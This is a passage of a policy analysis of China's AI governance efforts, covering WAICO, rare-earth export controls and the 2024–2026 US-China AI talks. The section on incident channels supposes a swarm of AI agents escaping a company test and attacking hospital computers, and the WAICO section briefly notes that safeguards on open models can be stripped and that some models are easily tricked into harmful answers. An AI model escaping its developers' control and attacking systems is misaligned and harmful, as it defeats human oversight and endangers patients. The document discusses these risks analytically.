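Chinese officials have an alternative to the plans they criticise. Since 2024 China has drafted a UN resolution on AI, published an action plan and founded an intergovernmental body in Shanghai, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). All three are mainly meant to spread AI to countries that have little of it, and none would stop anyone from building a dangerous model. China has also built up its own export controls, chiefly on minerals that foreign factories need, and these are open to the same questions that China raises about American controls on chips.

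### UN resolutions and the 2025 action plan

The UN General Assembly adopted the Chinese resolution on AI capacity-building without a vote on 1 July 2024. The resolution covers only civilian uses and is meant to help countries get the skills, data and computing power to use AI. More than 140 states co-sponsored it, and the United States supported it. It calls for a fair and non-discriminatory business environment, which Chinese diplomats can quote against the chip controls. American diplomats could accept this wording because the resolution doesn't oblige anyone to sell anything. It created no fund, so the help depends on what individual governments choose to give.

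China had a smaller part in the UN's two new AI bodies, the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations, and China joined the consensus when the General Assembly settled their terms in August 2025. The panel has 40 experts, at most two from any country, who assess the evidence without telling governments what to do. When the Assembly appointed them in February 2026, China voted in favour and the United States voted against. The Dialogue held its first session in July 2026. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, thinks these UN efforts cannot lead to binding rules, and notes that nobody involved is discussing a treaty to regulate AI.

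The Chinese government published its Global AI Governance Action Plan on 26 July 2025, three days after the White House published a plan for winning the AI race. Most of its 13 points are about building things such as data centres, power supply, shared data sets and open-source communities. In the point on safety, the government proposes risk assessments, common methods of testing models, shared information about threats and preparation for emergencies. An international agency could do all of that, but the plan relies on voluntary cooperation and includes no inspectors or limits on compute.

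On the same day, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). That November, Xi took up the idea at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in South Korea. By June 2026 the government was stepping up preparations for the organisation, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026).

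### What WAICO's founding agreement provides

Twenty-nine countries, including China, signed the agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes an independent intergovernmental organisation, based in Shanghai, that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa and Kenya were among the founders. Representatives of Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam met an assistant foreign minister to sign on 31 July, according to the ministry's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By mid-August there were 38 signatories.

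SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), from a European office that follows Chinese standards policy, lists 37 participating countries. It cites a Chinese estimate that they account for nearly half of the world's land and population. Their share of each is closer to two-fifths, and China has more than 40% of their combined population.

According to Magliveras's article-by-article analysis of the agreement, WAICO deals only with civilian AI and does not provide for inspections. Its functions include matching members that need AI products with members that can supply them, helping with capacity-building, coordinating strategies, rules and technical standards, and encouraging open-source software. It is also supposed to bring global AI governance closer to the UN's own process.

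The agreement creates only two organs, a Council that makes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. The Council can add working groups and admit observers. It is meant to decide by consensus, but if that fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can carry a decision, as long as two-thirds of all members attend. Once all 38 signatories have ratified, a quorum will be 26 members, and 18 votes will be enough if all 26 vote. China has no veto, so the other members could in principle outvote it, but they may hesitate to do so while they depend on it for training and technology.

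Members pay yearly contributions on a scale based on the Universal Postal Union's, which sorts countries into classes. WAICO may also earn money from projects and take gifts from companies, individuals and other governments. The Council must approve each gift, and no gift may distort the organisation's purposes. Compliance with that condition will need monitoring, because an AI company could fund a programme that recommends standards or connects buyers with suppliers.

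The WAICO agreement takes effect once three states have ratified it, and Magliveras points out that the organization could start work with just those three members, two of whom would form a quorum. The IAEA needed 18 ratifications, at least three of them from a group of five leading nuclear countries that included the United States and the Soviet Union. The low threshold lets WAICO start quickly, but also without any country other than China that builds frontier AI.

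China's legislature voted to ratify the WAICO agreement on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Three days later, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said China was the first country to ratify it and was working to get the organisation running, Xinhua reported. WAICO needed two more ratifications at that point.

China has made the most specific offers so far. In Shanghai in July, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years and gave 30 countries access to a Chinese AI tool that warns of dangerous weather (Ng and Chan, 2026, *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world*). If all the training places went to WAICO's 37 other signatories, each would get about 27 a year. That could help a small country's weather service or health ministry, but it is not enough to build an AI industry.

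### WAICO beside an IAEA-style agency

Before the signing, an article on Völkerrechtsblog, a blog about international law, discussed Li's proposal and recommended a treaty body, citing the IAEA as a precedent. The body would harmonise safety standards, monitor compliance and help transfer technology. The agreement that governments signed includes work on standards and technology but not monitoring.

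| Function | IAEA-style agency, in most proposals | WAICO, under its founding agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Standards | Sets safety standards that developers must meet | Coordinates members' rules and technical standards |
| Technical help | Shares benefits with countries that accept the rules | Offers training, joint research and a platform for suppliers and users |
| Inspection | Checks chips, data centres or models | None among its functions |
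| Response to breaches | Reports violations, which could lead to sanctions or loss of supply | None among its functions |

WAICO most resembles the proposed international agency in setting standards. Magliveras thinks that WAICO could adopt binding principles without a new treaty, and that the UN would then find them hard to ignore. But a binding standard without inspection depends on each government to check its own companies. Veronika Blablová is one of the experts in *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), from CEIAS, a Slovak institute for Asian studies. She expects Chinese norms to spread more through the infrastructure and models that countries adopt than through documents.

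WAICO is likely to provide more technical help than an AI inspectorate would. Unlike under the nuclear bargain, members could get this help without admitting inspectors. This fits China's position on "peaceful uses", but it leaves WAICO with little to withhold from a member that behaves recklessly.

If a company in a member state trained a model that could break into power grids, nobody at WAICO would be responsible for finding out before its release. The company would have broken no WAICO rule, though the organisation could meet to discuss the model afterwards. WAICO would have even less influence over an American company, and the dangers that led Amodei to call for a slowdown came from American systems. WAICO's civilian scope also excludes military AI.

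WAICO could add to one of these dangers because it is supposed to encourage open-source AI, and anyone who downloads an open model can try to remove its safeguards. Blablová cites studies in which some leading Chinese models were easier to trick into harmful answers than comparable Western ones. She also sees an opportunity for WAICO to promote more rigorous testing as these models spread. WAICO's stated purposes include addressing AI risks jointly, so the Council could set up a working group on frontier models without changing the agreement.

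The IAEA also inspected relatively little in its first years, and its safeguards became far more extensive after the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But its statute provided for inspectors from the beginning, whereas WAICO's members would first have to agree to have them.

### Whether WAICO is an exclusive club

No G7 or European Union country has joined WAICO, and neither has India. Critics see it as a Chinese club. Michael Caster of the free-speech organisation ARTICLE 19, writing for CEIAS, says that China uses the phrase "true multilateralism" to justify parallel institutions under its own leadership. He expects WAICO to make Chinese approaches to AI governance seem normal, so that its members promote them elsewhere. Blablová is less alarmed and thinks WAICO seems mostly to group together projects that China already runs with individual countries.

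Chinese officials reply that WAICO membership is open. Any state may apply, the agreement sets no political or technical conditions, and Xinhua quotes Guo welcoming more members. WAICO is more open in this respect than Pax Silica, which chooses its partners. However, the Council must approve each application. If it rejected Japan or Ukraine, for example, the claim of openness would be hard to maintain, but no such case has arisen.

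The absence of the United States is poor evidence that WAICO excludes anyone, since the US government has drafted a warning to its partners against joining. India probably has different reasons for staying out. Ludovika, a Hungarian university publication, cites Pakistan's membership and India's interest in European regulation as a model. WAICO may still be unrepresentative if its critics refuse to join.

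An organisation open to every state also leaves out Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips and which China does not recognise as a state. Taiwan is not a member of the IAEA either, but the agency still inspects its nuclear material under older agreements. An organisation would need a similar arrangement to monitor chips, and the Chinese government would find it awkward to approve one.

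The Chinese defence is weaker on who writes the rules. Countries that join now must accept a charter that others wrote, on China's initiative, for an organisation in a Chinese city. They do get a vote, which countries outside the G7 do not have at G7 summits. SESEC leaves open whether WAICO will be pluralist or will mostly spread Chinese-led standards. WAICO's voting rules would allow pluralism, but there is no record to judge until the Council has taken some contested decisions.

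WAICO also fits poorly with the Chinese demand that the United Nations be the main channel for AI governance. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), summarising a report by the Chinese business magazine Caixin, places WAICO outside the UN system. In a November 2026 commentary, the state newspaper *Economic Daily* praised China's quick ratification as a response to governance that is badly fragmented and gives developing countries too little say. A new organisation with 38 members may give those countries more say, but it probably adds to the fragmentation.

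UN Secretary-General Guterres attended the WAICO signing and called the organization a "natural development" of China's 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He did not treat it as a rival. In the same speech, he said that "a handful of countries or a handful of companies" cannot govern AI. Chinese officials could quote that remark against the G7, but so could critics of WAICO against China if the Council turned out to follow Chinese wishes.

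Li proposed WAICO in July 2025, five months before the Americans launched Pax Silica. The proposal fits better with China's 2024 capacity-building campaign than with Pax Silica, though WAICO may since have become a reply to the American group. Some observers see it as one, including George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group, whom Ng and Chan quote.

On the evidence so far, WAICO does not select its members by alliance or withhold technology from outsiders, so it is not an exclusive club in the sense Chinese officials usually mean. But it is not truly multilateral either, because it is outside the United Nations.

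### China's controls on rare earths

Chinese writers often contrast WAICO with American policy. PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* summarises an analysis in which a Chinese open-source research institute describes two paths for AI governance, a multilateral and open one led by China and an American one based on export controls and exclusive groups. This contrast is oversimplified, because China also controls exports and dominates the market for some goods more than the United States dominates the market for chips.

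Rare earths are 17 metals used in strong magnets for cars, weapons, hard drives and factory machinery. China refines about nine-tenths of the world's supply. On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China's commerce ministry began requiring export licences for seven of these metals and for magnets that contain them. China's magnet exports that May were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier. Ford closed a plant in Chicago for a week, and Indian carmakers, who had no part in the dispute, waited months for licences.

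In October 2025 the ministry announced much wider rules. It added five more metals and claimed authority over some foreign-made goods if Chinese rare earths accounted for as little as 0.1% of their value. China had long condemned the United States for controlling some foreign goods made with American technology in a similar way. The ministry also ordered case-by-case review of exports for making advanced chips or for developing AI with potential military uses. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October, it suspended the new rules for a year but kept its April rules.

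| Chinese measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Licences to export certain AI technologies, such as algorithms that recommend content | In force since August 2020 |
| Licences for gallium and germanium, used in some chips | In force since August 2023 |
| Ban on exporting technology for making rare-earth magnets | In force since December 2023 |
| Ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | Imposed December 2024, suspended November 2025 to 27 November 2026 |
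| Licences for seven rare earths and related magnets | In force since April 2025 |
| Wider rare-earth rules, including the 0.1% test | Announced October 2025, suspended to 10 November 2026 |
| General restrictions on exporting AI models | Under discussion in 2026 |

Chinese officials defend some of these measures as countermeasures, and the timing often supports that. For example, China banned gallium sales to the United States one day after the American chip rules of December 2024. A country that wants fewer barriers can consistently impose one to get another removed, and the Chinese government did suspend its broadest rules as part of a bargain.

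China also defends its export controls as nonproliferation. In October 2025 the commerce ministry said that rare earths have military uses, that licensing them was a duty and not a ban, and that it would approve civilian applications that met the rules. It added that the American control list had more than 3,000 items and the Chinese one about 900. That comparison proves little, since one item can matter more than a hundred others. But the nonproliferation claim is reasonable, because guided missiles and fighter aircraft do use rare-earth magnets, and China has accepted since before the chip dispute that states may control such goods.

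The two defences are hard to reconcile. If a licence requirement protects the world from weapons, trading it for lower tariffs would be irresponsible. If it is a bargaining tool, the nonproliferation argument is at least partly a pretext. The same objection applies to the American decision to let Nvidia sell restricted chips in exchange for a share of the proceeds.

China has also defended its rare-earth controls on one ground while using them for another purpose. For years it limited exports with quotas and duties, which it described as conservation measures. In 2014 the World Trade Organization ruled against it, partly because the limits favoured Chinese manufacturers, and China dropped the quotas the following year. The reasoning that Chinese commentators apply to American safety proposals implies that other countries should now distrust any protective reason China gives. Anyone who finds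 that inference too hasty should also find it too hasty when applied to an international AI agency.

The strongest distinction in China's favour is that most of its mineral controls seem meant to gain leverage, while American officials wanted the chip controls to preserve a lead. A foreign carmaker that gets its licence can go on making cars as before. But China's ban on exporting magnet-making technology keeps other countries from learning a process in which China leads. A country that mines rare earths and wants to make its own magnets could accuse China of keeping it at the low end of the supply chain, as Chinese officials accuse the United States of doing to China.

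### The debate over exporting AI models

A general restriction on exporting AI models would be a much larger change for China, because Chinese developers have released many of their best models for anyone to download. In Shanghai in July 2026, Xi urged the world to seize the "historic opportunity" of open-source AI, according to the economist Alicia García Herrero, writing for CEIAS. In the same speech, he criticised the overstretching of national security. These statements would have made a ban soon afterwards difficult to explain.

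Such a restriction could begin the way the existing licences for AI technologies did. In August 2020, while Trump was trying to force the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok, the Chinese government added recommendation algorithms to its export control list. This gave it a say in any sale without requiring a new law.

China also has commercial reasons to restrict its models. García Herrero argues that free Chinese models take customers and pricing power from American companies but leave Chinese developers with little profit, since nobody can charge much for something others can copy. Keeping the best models closed might help those developers earn more, but it would also weaken WAICO, whose appeal, in Blablová's view, is that it could offer AI capabilities to its members.

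A Chinese restriction on releasing models could not recall those that people have already downloaded, so it would apply mainly to later and more capable ones. Safety could be a good reason for it, because a published model gives attackers the same capabilities as everyone else, and supporters of an AI agency have asked for this kind of caution for years. Many models would be both dangerous and valuable, and foreign governments would still have to judge which of these was China's reason for withholding them.

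Chinese officials ask almost the same question about American chips. Outsiders could answer it more easily if the government published the tests it based each refusal on and applied them equally to models it kept for domestic use. An international body could check those tests, but WAICO's members have not given WAICO that job.

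## What China has agreed to despite the charge

Chinese officials have accepted several Western proposals on AI since 2024, the latest eleven days after *Global Times* called Amodei's plan a "Cold War playbook". If they acted on the view that such proposals are meant to contain China's technology, they would turn most of them down. Either the charge affects policy less than its frequency suggests, or it rules out only some kinds of agreement.

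### Three explanations and what they predict

Chinese officials may believe the charge. If so, they would refuse any Western-designed limit on AI, even if it were offered with chips, and would say the same in private as in public. They might still agree to talks, because talks alone would not restrict China's AI development.

Chinese officials may also be using the containment charge to bargain for relief from the chip controls. If so, they would probably say, or at least hint, that their cooperation depends on that relief. They would raise chips in talks about AI safety, slow or suspend those talks when the United States tightened its controls, and become more willing to accept limits if the controls were loosened.

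The charge may instead be aimed mainly at audiences in China and in developing countries. Officials can use it to explain at home why Chinese companies cannot buy the best chips, and to recruit developing countries to WAICO. If so, they would make the charge loudly in state media and at international conferences, say little about it in meetings with Americans, and sign agreements that suited them.

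These explanations overlap, because an official can believe the charge and also find it useful. They differ most on how an official would respond to an offer of chips in return for limits subject to inspection. Someone who believed the charge would be suspicious of the offer, while someone using it to bargain would want to discuss the terms.

### The Geneva talks and the Lima understanding

The two governments held their first talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's North America department, led the Chinese delegation. Tarun Chhabra, then at the National Security Council, co-led the American delegation; he later testified for Anthropic in favour of chip controls. In its account of the meeting, the American government mentioned concern about misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese government said in its account that it had stated its stern position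 on American restrictions and suppression in the field of AI. The governments issued no joint text and held no second round while Biden was president.

Chinese officials raised the chip controls in a closed meeting about AI risk, as the bargaining explanation predicts. But they also told the public they had done so, which is equally consistent with a message meant for audiences at home.

Biden and Xi went further in Lima on 16 November 2024 when, by both governments' accounts, they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022, and in May 2024 an American official publicly urged China and Russia to match it. In Lima, China accepted a limit on AI that Western governments had framed first, as it had accepted the British declaration at Bletchley a year earlier, so its officials were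 not refusing everything of Western design.

China gave up little in the Lima understanding, however. It bound both countries equally, required no inspection and left Chinese companies free to train any model they liked. China does not seem to have gone back on it when the United States tightened the chip controls again that December.

### The Washington summit of September 2026

In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed to new AI safety talks at their Beijing summit in May 2026. China agreed even though former American officials had recommended the talks as a way to learn about its advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Some Americans evidently valued even talks partly as a source of intelligence, which is how Chinese critics fear monitoring would be used.

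The weeks before the talks were tense. On 31 August, Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) described China as setting terms for the dialogue. The commerce ministry's complaint about technological hegemony followed on 9 September, and the *Global Times* editorial on 14 September. On 20 September, Vice-Premier He Lifeng met US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in New York for trade talks. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) has only one sentence on AI, at the end, despite its headline. The United States had not loosened its chip controls in the meantime, so China cannot have made that a firm condition for the meeting.

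China and the United States agreed to keep talking and were discussing a proposed system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). Before the talks, Reuters reported that the United States wanted to discuss cooperation on monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks (*US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks*, 2026).

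China's state radio (2026) called the New York exchange the first AI dialogue and placed it under the mechanism for trade consultations. A diplomat had led the Chinese side in Geneva, but He Lifeng led it in New York. He also negotiates tariffs and export controls, so he could easily trade a concession on AI safety for one on chips. This arrangement is some of the best evidence for the bargaining explanation, though Bessent handles both AI and trade for the United States, and China may only have been matching the American choice.

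Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. AI is the seventh of eight items in Xinhua's list of outcomes (2026), which doesn't mention chips or export controls. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), from ChinaTechNews.com, quotes the two governments' texts on AI, which are almost the same. Their accounts of the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, differ much more.

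| Subject | Chinese account | American account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue (September) | China-U.S. AI Dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue |
| Its status | The two sides agreed to establish it | The two countries established it |
| Next exchange | "in November 2026" | "by November 2026" |
| Incidents | A channel for AI incidents | A channel for SI incidents |
| AI at the Shenzhen meeting | Xi asked for coordination against safety risks and for AI to stay under human control | Bessent said the leaders agreed that humans must take part in military decisions involving AI |
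| Chips at the Shenzhen meeting | Not mentioned | Bessent said that Trump took a "very firm line" and that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said the two sides had agreed to use the term. The Chinese texts, however, use only "AI". Berkowitz adds that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

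Neither government committed itself to much. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), another ChinaTechNews.com page, reports that Trump said at the September meeting that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. It quotes Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who saw the working-level arrangements as an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized".

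Chinese state media changed its tone quickly. On 29 September a commentary in the *People's Daily* app praised two AI powers for choosing to play to their strengths instead of guarding against each other. On state radio, Diao Daming of Renmin University said that both countries had the ability and the responsibility to manage the pace and direction of AI development. Managing the pace is close to what Amodei had asked for, though Diao was not endorsing Amodei's plan. Two weeks earlier, Chinese commentators had treated Amodei's request as a trap. Officials who were sure it was a trap would probably not have let state radio broadcast the phrase. The change fits either of the other two explanations, because both allow the government to tone down the charge when it has something to gain.

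### The November round

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. According to the second ChinaTechNews.com page, he also expected the two governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. This would be a notable step for the United States, because the network of safety institutes compares such methods without China.

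Six days later the Commerce Department published its rule against remote use of advanced chips. China's commerce ministry (2026) replied on 17 November that the rule departed from the leaders' "important consensus", and threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted. Phoenix Television (2026) reports that foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the rule economic coercion and unreasonable suppression of China's high-tech industry. Neither the ministry's reply nor Guo's reported remarks mention the AI dialogue.

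Xi met Trump two days after these statements. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination on the safety risks of AI. If China had been using safety cooperation to bargain for chips, the meeting would have been an obvious opportunity to withhold it, but Xi asked for more. However, he was also hosting a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders that week and had reason to avoid a quarrel.

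The leaders may have discussed chips in private. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent on a "very firm line", a phrase that could describe what Trump told Xi or only American policy in general. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) treats the new restrictions as background to the meeting and does not report any exchange about them.

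No account of a separate session of the dialogue seems to have appeared by the start of December. On 17 November EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the session as due, and noted that public statements left out who would staff the incident channel and what would happen after an alert. The leaders' conversation may have replaced the session, or officials may have met without announcing it. Either way, the public record contains no testing methods exchanged by the two sides and no agreed definition of an incident.

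The most specific result reported from Shenzhen is Bessent's statement that the leaders had agreed AI should not be autonomous in major military actions, which would extend the Lima understanding well beyond nuclear weapons. The Chinese readout says only that AI should always remain under human control. That phrase could include weapons, but it could equally refer to civilian systems, so Bessent's account is not yet good evidence of a Chinese commitment.

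### Whether China has named a price

No Chinese official seems to have said publicly that cooperation on AI safety depends on easing the chip controls, which would be a clear example of the bargaining explanation. Several public statements come close.

At a press conference on 13 November, a Bloomberg reporter asked whether planned American curbs would break the trade truce. According to the Chinese business site TMTPost (2026), foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning answered that China opposed the abuse of export controls and that both sides should carry out what their leaders had agreed. Mao did not say that the truce or the AI talks were at risk. The commerce ministry was more forceful four days later, when it threatened countermeasures, but it did not specify them, and its usual ones concern trade.

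The closest wording is in a commentary of 1 October by China Economic Net (2026), a website of the state newspaper *Economic Daily*. It warns that building technology and trade barriers will only raise the cost of innovation and "compress the room for bilateral cooperation". This links barriers to cooperation as a prediction, not a demand, and such a commentary does not commit the government. The commentary also expresses hope that the two countries will use the dialogue to improve risk assessment and build rules for global governance.

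The commentary in the *People's Daily* app interprets "fairness", one of the three principles the leaders adopted for relations between their countries, as not seeking one-sided absolute advantage. American officials who want to keep the largest possible lead in AI would have trouble meeting that standard. Chinese negotiators could later cite the principle against the chip controls, although the commentary does not mention chips and the AI dialogue does not formally depend on the principle.

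The lack of a stated condition is informative because the Chinese government has set conditions on talks before. In August 2022 it suspended climate talks and several military channels with the United States after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. In July 2024, two months after the Geneva meeting, it halted consultations on nuclear arms control over American arms sales to Taiwan and told the United States to create the conditions for dialogue. It has not publicly suspended the AI talks or set conditions on them over the chip rules of December 2024 and November 2026.

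China's rare-earth controls also give it a stronger bargaining tool than withholding cooperation on AI safety. When China suspended the broadest of these controls in 2025, the United States suspended a rule that would have extended its restricted list to subsidiaries of the companies on it. American factories need rare earths immediately, but the Trump administration was not pressing for AI safety cooperation, so withholding it would have created little pressure.

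China's chip purchases also fit poorly with the bargaining explanation. Bessent complained of a "paucity of orders" for the H200, and the Chinese government had kept most licensed chips out of the mainland. Officials who badly wanted relief would presumably have taken the chips on offer. But they may want something the United States has not offered, such as better chips or the machines to make their own.

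### Why an incident channel is easier to accept than an inspectorate

Suppose a swarm of AI agents escapes from a test at an American company, somewhat as in the incident that alarmed Amodei, and begins attacking hospital computers in China. Without a warning, Chinese officials might mistake this for an attack by the US government. A message through the channel could explain what the software was and how to block it, without revealing how many chips had trained the model, where they were or how the company had connected them.

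The country sending the alert would decide what to include, and nobody would visit a data centre to check. Inspections would require a register of chips and access to sites, which Chinese critics expect American officials to exploit. But a government that sent an alert would be admitting that a company had lost control of a system, and might reveal a weakness for others to attack. Governments could therefore be tempted to stay silent, and the published texts include no way for either side to find out if the other had done so.

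The channel also sets no limit on compute or capability. It does not stop a country from catching up, so the lock-in charge does not apply. American officials can accept it because it does not slow the leader either. In AsiaOne's report, Bessent calls the American technological lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models and insists that the safeguards on military AI have nothing to do with competition.

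The IAEA handles accident notification and inspections under separate agreements. Within five months of the Chernobyl accident in 1986, states had negotiated a convention that requires them to notify the agency and affected countries of nuclear accidents that could spread radiation across borders. China joined it in 1987. The inspection agreements took far longer to develop. An incident channel between two governments is therefore a small version of something an IAEA-style agency would probably do, and China has agreed to one without accepting such an agency's other functions.

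China's agreement to set up a channel does not guarantee that it will answer calls. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the Chinese defence ministry declined a call from the US defence secretary, although the two countries had a line for such calls. Using the AI channel during a serious incident would be much better evidence of Chinese cooperation than agreeing to set it up.

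### Where the explanations remain tied

The agreements rule out the strictest form of the belief explanation, but not a narrower one. Officials may believe that Western governments want to use limits on AI development to hold China back, but accept anything that leaves development alone. Everything China is known to have agreed to with the United States fits this version. The same agreements also fit the bargaining explanation, if China is waiting for a better offer before it accepts real limits, and the audience explanation, because none of them would embarrass the government at home.

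Xi's own remarks illustrate the difficulty. In Shanghai in July, before delegates from WAICO's founding countries, Xi criticised the overstretching of national security. In Washington two months later, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Xi's opening remarks stressed the two countries' shared "capability and responsibility" to manage AI for good. The audience explanation predicts this contrast. But a sincere believer would also be polite on a state visit, and a bargainer might leave the complaint to lower officials.

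Sarah Kreps of Cornell University offers an explanation for the modest results that doesn't depend on Chinese suspicions of containment. She told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes it hard to "take aggressive action together". Two rivals might have agreed to much the same things even if neither was particularly suspicious of inspectors.

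No American government has offered China chips in return for inspected limits on both countries, which is the offer that would best distinguish between the explanations. At the Asia-Pacific summit on 19 November, Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). As long as that is American policy, Chinese officials can call for coordination without having to say whether they would accept an inspectorate.

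Smaller tests of the bargaining explanation may come sooner. Ng reports that the trade truce runs until 10 January 2027 and that Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December. If China suspended the AI dialogue in response to new chip restrictions, that would strongly support the explanation. If the dialogue continued despite them, the explanation would look even weaker.

Britain's proposed "Manchester Compact" could provide another. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and said that Britain would pursue the compact during its G20 presidency in 2027. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. China does not seem to have responded officially in the first days after the announcement. It belongs to the G20, unlike the G7, so it would take part in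 the negotiations. It has already accepted general language on human control and a channel for incidents. Accepting independent checks would be a considerably bigger commitment, depending on who carried them out and what they were allowed to see.
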